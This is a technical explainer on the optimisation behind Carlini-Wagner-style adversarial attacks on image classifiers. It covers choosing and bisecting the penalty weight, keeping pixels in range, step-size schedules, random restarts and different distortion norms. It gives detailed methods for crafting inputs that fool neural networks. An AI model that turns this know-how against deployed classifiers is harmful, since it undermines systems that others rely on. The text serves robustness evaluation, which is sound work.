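For any linear score with weights $w$ and starting value $s$, the threshold is $c^* = 2s/\|w\|^2$. Since the distance to the boundary is $d = s/\|w\|$, $c^*$ also equals $2d/\|w\|$. The threshold is therefore higher when the boundary is farther away or the slope $\|w\|$ is smaller.

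Squaring the distortion changes how the minimiser reaches the boundary as $c$ increases. With the plain $L_2$ norm, the distortion rises at rate 1 from the start while the score falls at rate 5, so the minimiser stays at the original input until $c$ exceeds 0.2, then jumps to the boundary. This is the condition $c > 1/|\nabla f|$ from the previous section. The squared norm has zero slope at the original input, so any positive $c$ moves the minimiser away from it.

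### Exact and squared penalties

Optimisation theory calls a penalty exact if some finite weight recovers the solution of the constrained problem. The positive part of the score is an exact penalty in this example. Its square is not. If the loss is $\max(s, 0)^2$, setting the gradient to zero gives $\delta = -c\,s\,(3, 4)$, and the remaining score satisfies $s = 2 - 25cs$, or

$$s = \frac{2}{1 + 25c}.$$

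This is positive for every finite $c$.

| $c$ | Score left, plain penalty | Length of $\delta$ | Score left, squared penalty | Length of $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.375 | 0.125 | 0.889 | 0.222 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.571 | 0.286 |
| 0.16 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.077 | 0.385 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.008 | 0.398 |

Abbasov (2026), in *The Unified Separation Condition*, explains the difference by the slope at the boundary. The plain penalty still has a nonzero slope just outside the permitted region, so a finite weight can outbid whatever the main objective gains by staying outside. A squared penalty flattens out there, and its pull fades as the search gets close. Raising the weight to compensate makes the problem ill-conditioned, meaning that the objective curves far more sharply in some directions than in others. In the example, the ratio of the two curvatures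 is $1 + 25c$, which is 2,501 at $c = 100$. Gradient descent then needs tiny steps to stay stable across the boundary and makes almost no progress along it. (A positive confidence margin would let a squared penalty cross at a finite weight, because it moves the point where the loss goes flat to the far side of the boundary.)

Cross-entropy, here $\log(1 + e^s)$, keeps falling past the boundary, so the minimiser of the weighted sum does not stop there as $c$ increases. In the example, the minimiser reaches the boundary at $c = 0.32$, and at $c = 1$ it is 0.62 from the original, about 1.5 times the necessary distance. A search with cross-entropy therefore has to get close to the right weight, whereas with the margin loss any weight above the threshold works, at least on a linear classifier.

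### Does a suitable weight always exist?

Carlini and Wagner claim without proof that some weight gives the penalised and constrained problems the same solution. This is true only under certain conditions.

For convex problems, Zhou and Lange (2012) state in *Path Following in the Exact Penalty Method of Convex Programming* that the constrained and penalised problems have the same minimisers if the weight exceeds every Lagrange multiplier and some point strictly satisfies the constraints. A Lagrange multiplier is the rate at which the best attainable objective worsens as a constraint tightens. In the linear example, the smallest squared distance is $s^2/25$ for a starting score of $s$, and its derivative at $s = 2$ is 0.16, the threshold found above. Without convexity, their result guarantees only that the constrained solution is a local minimum of the penalised objective, and it requires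 a further condition on curvature.

A neural network's misclassified region is not convex, so this guarantee does not cover it. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a one-dimensional problem in which no fixed weight works. The problem is to minimize $\cos x$ on $[0, \pi/2]$ subject to $\sin x \le \varepsilon$, and the solution is where $\sin x = \varepsilon$. But the weighted sum $\cos x + c \sin x$ is concave, so its minimum is always at an end of the interval. When $c < 1$ the minimum is at $\pi/2$, which violates the constraint. When $c > 1$ it is at 0, which satisfies the constraint but gives $\cos x$ its largest value on the interval.

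This example doesn't refute Carlini and Wagner, because it penalises the constraint function even where the constraint holds. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties that apply only when the constraint is violated, such as Carlini and Wagner's logit margin cut off at zero. Cutting off the sine at the constraint boundary repairs the example. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the objective $\cos x + c \max(\sin x - 0.5,\ 0)$ has its global minimum at the right point once $c$ exceeds $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, whereas the Lagrange multiplier is only 0.58. Between those two values, the right point is a local minimum, but the objective is lower at the far end of the interval. A non-convex problem can thus need a weight well above the multiplier. Cross-entropy has no cut-off, so the objection applies fully to Szegedy and colleagues' original objective.

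The claim does require a minimum slope. Suppose $f$ is at least $a$ times the distance to the misclassified region, for some $a > 0$, and let $r$ be the distance from a correctly classified valid input to the nearest misclassified one. Moving there lowers the weighted loss by at least $c \cdot a \cdot r$ and lengthens the perturbation by at most $r$. If $c > 1/a$, the move always lowers the objective, so the minimiser must be misclassified, and among misclassified inputs the objective is just the distance. This argument does not require convexity. It also works for squared distance with a larger $c$, because squared distance also rises at a bounded rate inside the box.

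Carlini and Wagner's networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 consist of linear operations, maxima and ReLU units, which replace negative values by zero. Their logits are therefore linear on each of finitely many pieces of the box. For such functions, some positive $a$ exists whenever the target class can be reached, so the claim is true for these networks with the logit margin. However, $a$ can be very small, and $c$ must then be very large. For smooth functions the claim can fail. Abbasov gives an example of minimising $x$ under constraints that amount to $x^2 = 0$. The slope of the violation $x^2$ shrinks to zero at the only permitted point, $x = 0$, and the penalised objective $x + cx^2$ has its minimum at $-1/(2c)$, which is nonzero for every finite $c$.

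When several adversarial examples are tied for closest, the weight must be large enough for the one where the adversarial loss has the shallowest slope. According to *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018), a penalty that is exact for the whole problem must be exact at every globally optimal solution, although in the convex case exactness at one of them is enough.

### Why a larger weight does worse on a network

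The analysis so far concerns the global minimiser, which gradient descent on a network may never find. If it always did, every weight above the threshold would work equally well, as in the linear example. But when Carlini and Wagner ran the logit margin on MNIST with weights $c$ from 0.01 to 100, the search rarely succeeded below 0.1 and always succeeded above 1, where the adversarial examples moved farther from the originals as $c$ grew.

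They attribute this to greedy early steps. The gradient of the objective is $2\delta + c\nabla f$, and its first term, which comes from the distortion, is zero at the start whatever the weight. The first step therefore follows the adversarial loss alone, and $c$ determines how soon the distortion term begins to matter. In the linear example, the ratio of the distortion term to the loss term at the boundary is $0.16/c$, which is 80% for $c = 0.2$ and 0.16% for $c = 100$.

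On a linear classifier, a large $c$ doesn't change where the search ends, because the gradient always points along the shortest path to the boundary. On a network, the gradient changes direction as the input moves. A search with a large $c$ follows these changes and can cross the boundary far from the nearest point. The distortion term then pulls the input straight back towards the original, and the search settles at a local minimum on that side of the original.

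Carlini and Wagner use the smallest $c$ that succeeds, so that gradient descent works on both terms at once. They found that the resulting distortion was within 5% of the best result over all the weights they tried for 70% of inputs, and within 30% for 98%. Even by that standard, the rule overstates the distance by more than 5% for 30% of inputs.

### Raising and bisecting

Nobody knows the threshold in advance, so the usual procedure brackets it:

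1. Start with a small $c$ and run gradient descent on the penalised objective.
2. If no adversarial example turns up, record $c$ as a lower bound, multiply it by a fixed factor and run again.
3. After the first success, record $c$ as an upper bound and try the midpoint of the two bounds.
4. Replace the upper bound after each success and the lower bound after each failure, until the allotted trials run out.
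5. Return the closest adversarial example from any trial.

The table shows this procedure on the linear example, starting from $c = 0.01$, multiplying $c$ by ten after a failure, and allowing nine trials. Each trial is assumed to find the exact minimiser, and a score of zero counts as a success.

| Trial | $c$ | Score left | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.875 | failure, raise |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.75 | failure, raise |
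| 3 | 1 | 0 | success, bisect |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0 | success |
| 5 | 0.325 | 0 | success |
| 6 | 0.2125 | 0 | success |
| 7 | 0.1563 | 0.047 | failure |
| 8 | 0.1844 | 0 | success |
| 9 | 0.1703 | 0 | success |

The last weight is 6% above the true threshold. The perturbation has not changed since the third trial, because on a linear classifier every successful weight gives the same one. The last six trials are worth running only on a neural network, where a smaller weight may lead to an adversarial example closer to the original input.

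The raising phase saves many trials. *Adversarial Examples can be Effective Data Augmentation for Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2021) gives pseudocode based on Carlini and Wagner's implementation, but with a different measure of similarity in place of distance. The pseudocode starts with $c$ at $10^{-3}$, sets the upper bound to $10^9$, and allows nine trials of 1,000 steps each. Bisecting that interval from the start would take more than 30 halvings to bring $c$ down to 0.16.

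Step 4 assumes a single threshold, with failures below it and successes above. This holds in the linear example, but not necessarily for gradient descent on a network, where an unlucky failure can send the bisection to the wrong half. Step 5 limits the effect of such errors. It also addresses a general limitation of penalty methods, which Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*. These methods do not guarantee a solution that satisfies the original constraint. A low value of the penalised objective does not establish which label the network assigns, so the procedure has to check the label itself.

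Carlini and Wagner's comparison of loss functions used 20 rounds of 10,000 steps, or 200,000 gradient computations per input and target. This was more than most cases needed, since they found that the optimiser came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 steps for 92% of cases. Their searches for the $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ norms use a simpler schedule, starting from a very low weight $c$, for example $10^{-4}$, and doubling it until the search succeeds or $c$ exceeds a limit such as $10^{10}$. In the linear example, doubling from $10^{-4}$ succeeds on the twelfth run, at 0.2048. If the search succeeds whenever the weight exceeds some threshold, and the starting weight is below it, no run uses more than twice that threshold.

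Zhou and Lange also approach from below, but they treat the minimiser as a continuous function of the weight and follow it as the weight increases from zero. In the linear example, this path is a straight line from the original input to the boundary, which it reaches at $c = 0.16$. The box constraint can bend the path. From the input $(0.9,\ 0.05)$, which has a score of 1.4, the second pixel reaches zero at $c = 0.025$ and can go no lower, so only the first pixel changes after that. The path reaches the boundary at $c = 0.27$, compared with 0.11 without the box. Their method applies to convex problems, so on a network it suggests what should happen but does not guarantee it.

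### How much the best weight varies

The formula $c^* = 2d/\|w\|$ implies that the threshold varies widely. On the same classifier, the input $(0.3,\ 0.2)$ has a score of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.016, a tenth of the earlier value. The threshold also depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing this classifier's weights and offset by ten raises the threshold for $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ from 0.16 to 1.6. If pixels run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, squared distances grow by a factor of 65,025, and the original threshold of 0.16 becomes about 10,400. A value of $c$ copied from another paper is a poor guide unless the pixel scale and the size of the logits match.

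Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) measured the variation on real networks (*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*). They ran Carlini and Wagner's search on MNIST with nine trials per image and plotted a histogram of the best weights. These ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$ (about 0.0005 to 32), a factor of 65,536 within one dataset. Networks trained on adversarial examples often needed larger weights, which agrees with the formula, because such training aims to increase $d$.

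A single weight therefore cannot work well for a whole test set. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) mentions fixing $c$ as a way to speed up the search. To test the effect of fixing $c$, Rony and colleagues compared the full schedule of nine weights with two schedules limited to 100 steps, one with a single fixed weight and one with four weights of 25 steps each. They tuned both short schedules by grid search on each dataset, so the fixed weight was already a good one. The table gives the results of their untargeted searches on 1,000 images per dataset. The average number of gradient computations is often below the maximum because the search could stop early.

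| Dataset | Weights × steps | Success | Mean $L_2$ distortion | Gradient computations | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 × 100 | 99.4% | 1.59 | 100 | 1.7 seconds |
| MNIST | 4 × 25 | 100% | 1.74 | 100 | 1.7 seconds |
| MNIST | 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 1.40 | 54,007 | 14 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 × 100 | 99.8% | 0.173 | 91 | 4.6 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 × 25 | 100% | 0.192 | 60 | 3.0 seconds |
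| CIFAR-10 | 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 0.154 | 36,009 | 30 minutes |
| ImageNet | 1 × 100 | 100% | 0.99 | 48 | 4.8 minutes |
| ImageNet | 4 × 25 | 100% | 1.58 | 63 | 6.3 minutes |
| ImageNet | 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 0.47 | 21,309 | 35 hours |

On the two small datasets, the full schedule reduces the distortion by about a tenth compared with the fixed weight, but requires several hundred times as much computation. On ImageNet, a collection of large photographs in 1,000 classes, it halves the distortion but takes a day and a half.

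Untargeted searches are easier than targeted ones. When Rony and colleagues took the hardest target class for each MNIST image, the search succeeded for only 31.7% of images with a fixed weight, 69.9% when it tried four weights and 100% when it tried nine. A hard target is usually farther from the image, so it needs a larger $c$ than the rest of the test set. The networks were ordinary and undefended, but anyone who ran only the fixed-weight search might have concluded that they resisted two thirds of the attacks.

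Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, ran a similar comparison with 100 steps in total. On CIFAR-10, a fixed weight succeeded for 87% of images and five weights for 99%. They conclude that one carefully tuned weight can work across a dataset, but not on ImageNet, where their fixed weight gave a mean distortion of 2.57 and five weights gave 1.70. Rony and colleagues found the opposite order on ImageNet, with 0.99 for the fixed weight, although both groups attacked Inception v3. The groups used different images and settings, and Zhang and colleagues measured distortion after rounding pixels to whole grey levels. Still, such a large gap between their results suggests that short searches depend heavily on tuning, and that we can learn little about the methods by comparing such searches.

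The same difficulty arises whenever a fixed weight is used in place of a constraint. Ramirez and colleagues describe a network that had to have at least half of its parameters equal to zero, and finding an acceptable weight took seven complete training runs. Each run of a search for adversarial examples takes less computation, but every input needs its own series of runs. The main reason for adjusting the weight during the search is to reduce this computation.

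### Oscillation at a fixed weight

The search doesn't settle even with a good weight. Zhang and colleagues explain that when the input reaches the required margin, the adversarial loss vanishes and the distortion term pulls the input back towards the original. The adversarial loss then reappears and pushes the input out again. The exact minimiser lies at the kink where the adversarial loss reaches zero. The gradient jumps there without passing through zero, so gradient descent with a fixed step size keeps stepping over the minimiser.

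In the linear example, using plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01, each step before the boundary adds $0.01\,(5c - 2t)$ to the perturbation's length $t$. Beyond the boundary, each step subtracts $0.02\,t$, whatever the weight $c$.

| $c$ | Steps until the first crossing | Largest distortion after that |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.59 |

With $c = 4$, a single step moves the input from just short of the boundary to a distance of 0.59, and the input then takes about 20 steps to return. The return steps are short, so one of them always lands just outside the boundary, within about 2% of the minimum distance. On a linear classifier, a search that keeps its closest adversarial example therefore comes close to the minimum, but one that returns its final iterate may overestimate it by almost half. Overshooting does more harm on a neural network, because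 the input can land where the gradient points in a different direction. Shrinking the step size over time reduces the oscillation.

A weight close to the threshold gives the smallest oscillations, which is another reason to choose the smallest successful $c$, but it also makes progress slow. At $c = 0.17$, the final value in the nine-trial search above, gradient descent needs about 140 steps to reach the boundary. A trial with fewer steps would fail, and the bisection would wrongly record the weight as too small. With 100 steps per trial, the smallest weight that succeeds is about 0.18, and with 25 steps it is 0.40, two and a half times the true threshold. Short trials therefore lead the search to larger weights, which cause larger oscillations. This may partly explain why, in Rony and colleagues' untargeted tests, four weights with 25 steps each gave larger distortions than one weight with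 100 steps on all three datasets.

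## Taking gradient steps while keeping the input valid

Testing each weight $c$ takes a run of gradient descent. Plain gradient descent doesn't enforce the box constraint, so a step can make a pixel darker than black or brighter than white. Several methods prevent this, but some interfere with the descent.

### One iteration

With squared $L_2$ distortion, one iteration consists of five operations:

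1. Run the current input through the network to get the logits, and from them the adversarial loss.
2. Compute the gradient of both terms. For the distortion it is simply $2\delta$. For the adversarial loss it takes a backward pass through the network, and the search multiplies the result by $c$.
3. Move the input a short way against the sum of the two gradients.
4. Make the input valid again, for instance by setting pixels above 1 to 1 and pixels below 0 to 0.
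5. Check the label of the new input. If the label is wrong and the distortion is smaller than for every earlier adversarial example, save the input.

The check needs the logits of the new input, which the next iteration computes anyway, so only the last step of a run requires an extra forward pass.

Take the linear classifier of the previous section, with score $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 1.5$, and start again from $(0.5,\ 0.5)$, which is 0.4 from the boundary. With $c = 1$ and a step size of 0.01, the first iteration finds a score of 2, a distortion gradient of zero and a loss gradient of $(3, 4)$. It moves the input to $(0.47,\ 0.46)$, where the score is 1.75. The search crosses the boundary on the ninth step:

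| Step | Distortion | Score | Label wrong? | Best distortion so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.373 | 0.135 | no | none |
| 9 | 0.416 | −0.078 | yes | 0.416 |
| 10 | 0.407 | −0.037 | yes | 0.407 |
| 11 | 0.399 | 0.004 | no | 0.407 |
| 12 | 0.441 | −0.206 | yes | 0.407 |

A search that returned its last iterate would fail if stopped after 11 steps and return an adversarial example with a distortion of 0.441 if stopped after 12, although it had already found one with a distortion of 0.407.

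This mistake was common. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues found in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) that projected gradient descent in the four most-used Python libraries for adversarial examples returned the last point even when the network classified it correctly. When they repeated the original evaluations of two defences, the search found and then discarded an adversarial example for 23% of the inputs for one defence and 33% for the other. The benchmark in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by recording the best perturbation found, whatever the attack's code returns.

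### Three ways to respect the box

Carlini and Wagner compare three methods. The first clips the input after each step, as in the list above. The second lets the optimised variable take any value and puts the clipping inside the objective, so that the network only receives the clipped input. The third replaces each pixel by a function of a new variable $w$ that can never leave the box:

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big).$$

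Each method can go wrong. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.9 and the adversarial loss falls at rate 1 as the pixel brightens. After five steps, changes in the other pixels have reversed this, so the loss now falls at rate 1 as the pixel darkens. The table shows what happens to the pixel with a step size of 0.06 and no distortion term.

| Method | Pixel after 5 steps | Steps after the reversal until it darkens |
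|---|---|---|
| Clipping after each step, plain gradient descent | 1 | 1 |
| Clipping after each step, with momentum | 1 | 4 |
| Clipping inside the objective | 1 | never |
| Change of variables with tanh | 0.909 | 1 |

Clipping after each step works well with plain gradient descent but less well with momentum, which moves the input along a running sum of past gradients. In the example, the sum keeps 90% of its value at each step and adds the new descent direction, so it reaches 4.1 by the fifth step even though the pixel has not moved since the second. The search then takes three steps to cancel the momentum from movement that clipping prevented. Croce and Hein avoid this in Auto-PGD, their version of projected gradient descent with an automatic step size, by computing momentum from the difference between the last two projected inputs. A pixel that has stayed at 1 then has no momentum and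 can move away immediately.

With clipping inside the objective, the second step takes the variable to 1.02. Every value above 1 gives the same clipped pixel, so the derivative of the adversarial loss is zero there and stays zero after the reversal. In Carlini and Wagner's formula, the clipping applies only to the adversarial loss, so the distortion term still pulls the variable back towards 0.9. From 1.2, however, with a step size of 0.01, the variable needs 55 steps to get back inside the box, during which the adversarial loss has no influence on it.

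The tanh method never gets completely stuck, but it is slow when a pixel is near 0 or 1. The derivative of the pixel value $x'$ with respect to $w$ is $2x'(1-x')$, which is 0.5 at mid-grey, 0.18 at 0.9 and 0.002 at 0.999. Plain gradient descent multiplies by this derivative twice, once in computing the gradient for $w$ and once in turning the change in $w$ back into a change in the pixel. For the same loss gradient, a pixel at 0.999 therefore moves about 63,000 times less than a mid-grey one. At exactly 0 or 1, $w$ would have to be infinite, which matters for MNIST because most of each image is pure black. Carlini and Wagner avoid this by using a scaling factor slightly larger than one half.

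*Daedalus* (2019), which describes an attack on object detectors, prefers tanh to the sigmoid and the arctangent because it generally gives larger gradients. The advantage over the sigmoid is only a matter of scale, though, since the sigmoid of $w$ equals $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w/2)+1)$, and a step size four times as large makes up for it.

In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST tests, all three methods succeeded on every input with the logit margin, the best of their seven losses. The mean $L_2$ distortions were:

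| Method | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping after each step | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Clipping inside the objective | 4.11 | 7.50 |
| Change of variables with tanh | 3.47 | 6.03 |

Flat regions thus increase distortion by about a fifth, while the other two methods are within 3% of each other. Clipping after each step did slightly better than tanh, even though the optimiser, Adam, uses momentum. With 10,000 steps per trial, a delay of a few steps probably does little harm, but it could matter more in a search limited to 100 steps. Carlini and Wagner nevertheless use tanh in their final $L_2$ search. The choice of method had a larger effect with the weaker losses. When the loss was the gap between probabilities, clipping after each step succeeded for 74% of the inputs, but with a mean distortion of 15.06, while tanh succeeded for only 44%, with a mean distortion of 3.22.

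A fixed-budget attack must satisfy both the size limit and the box constraint. Under an $L_\infty$ limit, the two constraints combine into a narrower range for each pixel. For example, a pixel at 0.9 that may change by at most 0.2 has to stay between 0.7 and 1. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Local Mixup* (2024) fits the tanh curve to each pixel's range, so no clipping is necessary.

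Croce and Hein (2021) point out in *Mind the Box* that earlier attacks under an $L_1$ limit wasted part of the budget by projecting onto the $L_1$ ball before clipping to the box. Suppose two pixels are at 0.9 and 0.5, a step would raise them by 0.5 and 0.3, and the limit is 0.4 in total. Projecting onto the ball reduces the changes to 0.3 and 0.1, and clipping then cuts the first to 0.1, so half of the budget goes unused. The nearest point that satisfies both constraints has changes of 0.1 and 0.3. Croce and Hein show that finding this point takes essentially no longer than projecting and then clipping, and using it made almost every attack in their tests stronger.

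### The direction and length of a step

With a loss gradient of $(3, 4)$ and a step size $s$, a raw step changes the input by $-s\,(3, 4)$. A normalised step divides the gradient by its length and gives $-s\,(0.6,\ 0.8)$, and a sign step gives $-s\,(1, 1)$. The fast gradient sign method uses the sign step, which suits the $L_\infty$ norm. For a linear loss, the normalised step reduces the loss most among steps of a given $L_2$ length. Among steps of a given $L_1$ length, the one that reduces it most changes only the coordinate with the largest absolute gradient.

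The length of a raw step depends on the scale of the logits, whereas the other two keep the same length even if all logits are multiplied by 100. Pintor and colleagues re-examined a defence that was originally evaluated with 50 unnormalised steps. The gradients were so small that the network still appeared to classify 77% of inputs correctly under attack. With normalised gradients and 100 steps, accuracy fell to 1%.

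Sign steps are standard for $L_\infty$ attacks, but they discard the relative sizes of the partial derivatives. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why raw gradient steps do worse. In a seven-step attack on a defended CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 8/255, sign steps reduced accuracy to 43.19% and raw steps to 44.54%. Sign steps pushed 86.9% of the pixel values to the limit, compared with 59.1% for raw steps.

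Clipping to the size limit was again part of the problem. It cuts large and small excesses to the same value, which loses the information in the raw gradient. Yang and colleagues let a hidden perturbation grow beyond the limit, compute the gradient at its clipped version and add that gradient to the hidden perturbation. The search never differentiates the clipping, so it avoids the flat region. With this method, accuracy fell to 42.88%. In 19 further comparisons, the method was never weaker than sign steps, but its largest advantage was about 1.2 percentage points.

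Sign steps also do not get shorter near a solution. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, rewrite a sign step of size $\alpha$ as a raw step whose size is $\alpha/|g_i|$ for coordinate $i$, where $g_i$ is the partial derivative. This step size grows without limit as $g_i$ approaches zero, while convergence normally requires it to shrink. They propose never letting a coordinate's step size increase. As evidence of instability, they report that adversarial examples found for one network succeeded against another 37.1% of the time after two steps but only 15.5% after twenty. This test measures transfer, however, and the rate may have fallen because the extra steps fitted the perturbation more closely to the first network.

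Carlini and Wagner almost exclusively use the Adam optimiser, which combines momentum with a separate step size for each coordinate. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. On the first step this ratio is just the sign of the gradient, so Adam begins with a sign step. If a partial derivative then alternates between $+1$ and $-1$, the average gradient nearly vanishes while the average square stays at 1, and with the usual settings the steps shrink to about 5% of their original length. This damps the oscillation at the boundary that occurs with plain gradient descent. Adam also suits the tanh method, because dividing by the size of the gradient removes one of the two small factors, so the pixel at 0.999 moves only about 250 times slower than a mid-grey one.

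Carlini and Wagner found that plain gradient descent, momentum and Adam all produced adversarial examples of the same quality, but Adam found them much faster. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, obtained a similar result for a minimum-norm attack under the $L_\infty$ norm. They tuned 12 combinations of loss, optimiser and step schedule separately for each of 12 defended networks. Gradient descent with a gradually falling step size was best on six of the nine CIFAR-10 networks and Adam on two, but the top three combinations on each network differed by less than 3% in median distortion. The choice of combination mattered more on one ImageNet network, where the third-best was 26% worse than the best.

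### Step sizes during a run

A suitable first step depends on the distance measure. On CIFAR-10, the augmented Lagrangian attack of Rony and colleagues reached a median distortion of 3.69 in the $L_1$ norm, 0.38 in the $L_2$ norm and 0.006 in LPIPS, a distance meant to match human perception. Because a step size that works for one of these would not work for another, they choose the initial step size separately for each input, so that the first step, after clipping to the box, produces a chosen distortion. About a tenth of the expected final distortion works well. On the linear classifier, where the final distortion is 0.4 and the gradient has length 5, this rule gives a first step of length 0.04 and a step size of 0.008. If the logits were ten times larger, the step size would be 0.0008 and the first step would be the same.

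The search has two tasks that call for different step sizes. The first is to find an adversarial example, which requires covering some distance, and steps that shrink too early may never get there. With normalised steps of constant length 0.03 and a sufficient weight, the search on the linear classifier crosses the boundary on the 14th step, at a distance of 0.42. If each step is instead 10% shorter than the one before, the steps add up to at most 0.3, so the search never reaches the boundary.

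Once the search has found an adversarial example, it has to shrink the perturbation, but constant steps move the input back and forth between 0.39 and 0.42, so the best distortion remains 5% above the minimum. Shorter steps can close this gap, so Rony and colleagues keep the step size constant until the first success and then reduce it exponentially, to a hundredth of its initial value by the end of the run. If the first success comes at step 14 of 100, each later step size is about 5% smaller than the last.

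Auto-PGD makes the same transition in a fixed-budget attack, which tries to maximize the loss. It starts with a step size of twice the budget $\varepsilon$ and checks its progress at set intervals (after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a 100-step run). It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous check increased the loss, or if the previous check left the step size unchanged and the highest loss found has not improved since then. After halving, it continues from the point with the highest loss so far.

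Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary projected gradient descent on the 43 defended models they used to test the losses. With the logit margin, Auto-PGD was stronger than all six on 37 models. It lowered average accuracy by about one percentage point more than the single best fixed-step version. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin produced a larger gain.

No schedule helps if the run is too short. Liang and colleagues recorded how many steps Auto-PGD and a minimum-norm attack took to find their best points on 88 CIFAR-10 images. The number varied widely between images and often exceeded the default limit of AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes both. Even 500 steps were not always enough. They recommend a solver that chooses each step by a line search, which tests how much progress a step makes before accepting it. The solver should stop when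 the solution is nearly stationary and satisfies the constraints to within a set tolerance.

### Random restarts

Gradient descent can still end in a poor local minimum, and a different starting point may lead to a better one. Carlini and Wagner draw random starting points from a ball around the original image. The ball's radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far, so any closer example must lie inside it.

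In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, more than 99.9% of points drawn uniformly from the ball lie at over 99% of the radius, before any clipping to the box. A restart therefore usually begins about as far from the original image as the adversarial example it is meant to improve on, but in a different direction. This means the distortion term influences even the first step, unlike in a run from the original image.

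Each restart takes as much computation as a full run, so implementations differ in how many they use. In the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, where 100% means matching the best known result at every distortion, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. They explain that such gaps often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss, so restarts may account for only part of the difference.

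## Measuring the size of the change

The examples so far have mostly used the squared $L_2$ norm as the distortion term because it is smooth. Other norms lead to different adversarial examples and usually need a different kind of search. The $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ norms have kinks that plain gradient descent handles badly, and the $L_0$ norm has no useful gradient.

A linear score makes the differences easy to see. Suppose the score is $3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$ plus a constant, and it has to fall by 1.4 to change the label. If every pixel has room to move, the smallest perturbations are:

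| Norm minimised | Perturbation | $L_0$ | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_2$ | (−0.30, −0.20, −0.10) | 3 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| $L_\infty$ | (−0.23, −0.23, −0.23) | 3 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| $L_1$ | (−0.47, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The squared $L_2$ norm spreads the change across pixels because small changes add very little to the distortion term. Moving a pixel by 0.01 adds only 0.0001, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient is worth changing a little, and each one changes in proportion to its gradient. On a network, this usually means almost every pixel changes. The $L_1$ norm grows at a constant rate from the start, so changing a pixel with a small gradient increases the weighted sum. The $L_1$ solution here also has the smallest possible $L_0$ norm, but so does lowering the second pixel alone by 0.7, since $L_0$ ignores the size of each change.

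### The largest single change

Carlini and Wagner tried adding $\|\delta\|_\infty$ directly to the weighted adversarial loss and got very poor results. The gradient of this norm is zero for every coordinate except the largest, so nothing penalizes a coordinate just below the maximum.

Suppose two pixels have changes of 0.50 and 0.49, and the adversarial loss falls at rate 1 as either change grows. With $c = 0.5$ and a step size of 0.05, the $L_\infty$ norm pushes the first change down harder than the loss pushes it up, so it falls to 0.475. Only the loss affects the second change, which rises to 0.515. The second change is now larger, so the next step reverses both moves and restores 0.50 and 0.49. The search can repeat this cycle forever. With a hundred pixels near the maximum, the norm would push down the change in only one of them at each step.

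Carlini and Wagner's remedy is to penalise every change above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(|\delta_i| - \tau,\ 0).$$

(The printed formula omits the absolute value, so it would leave out pixels that get darker.) With $\tau = 0.45$, the changes to both pixels in the example are above the threshold, and both shrink by 0.025 in the next step.

The threshold $\tau$ starts at 1. Whenever the search finds a solution with every change below $\tau$, it multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and runs again from that solution. It stops when some change stays above $\tau$. It takes about 17 reductions to reach 0.16, the average $L_\infty$ distortion for a random target on MNIST, and about 41 to reach 0.013, the average on CIFAR-10.

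The improvement over repeated small sign steps, which reached 0.19 on MNIST and 0.014 on CIFAR-10, was modest. With the easiest target for each CIFAR-10 image, sign steps reached 0.0078 and Carlini and Wagner's search reached 0.0092, which contradicts their statement that their searches found closer adversarial examples for every norm and dataset. They also write that they could give an ImageNet photograph any label by flipping the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of 1/255, or about 0.004. Their average changes were 0.004 for untargeted searches, but 0.006 for random targets and 0.01 for the hardest ones.

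### The total change and soft thresholding

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, added an $L_1$ term to Carlini and Wagner's objective:

$$\min_{\delta}\ c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

Statisticians call this mixture of $L_1$ and squared $L_2$ penalties an elastic net, which gives the elastic-net attack its name. With $\beta = 0$, the attack minimizes Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ objective.

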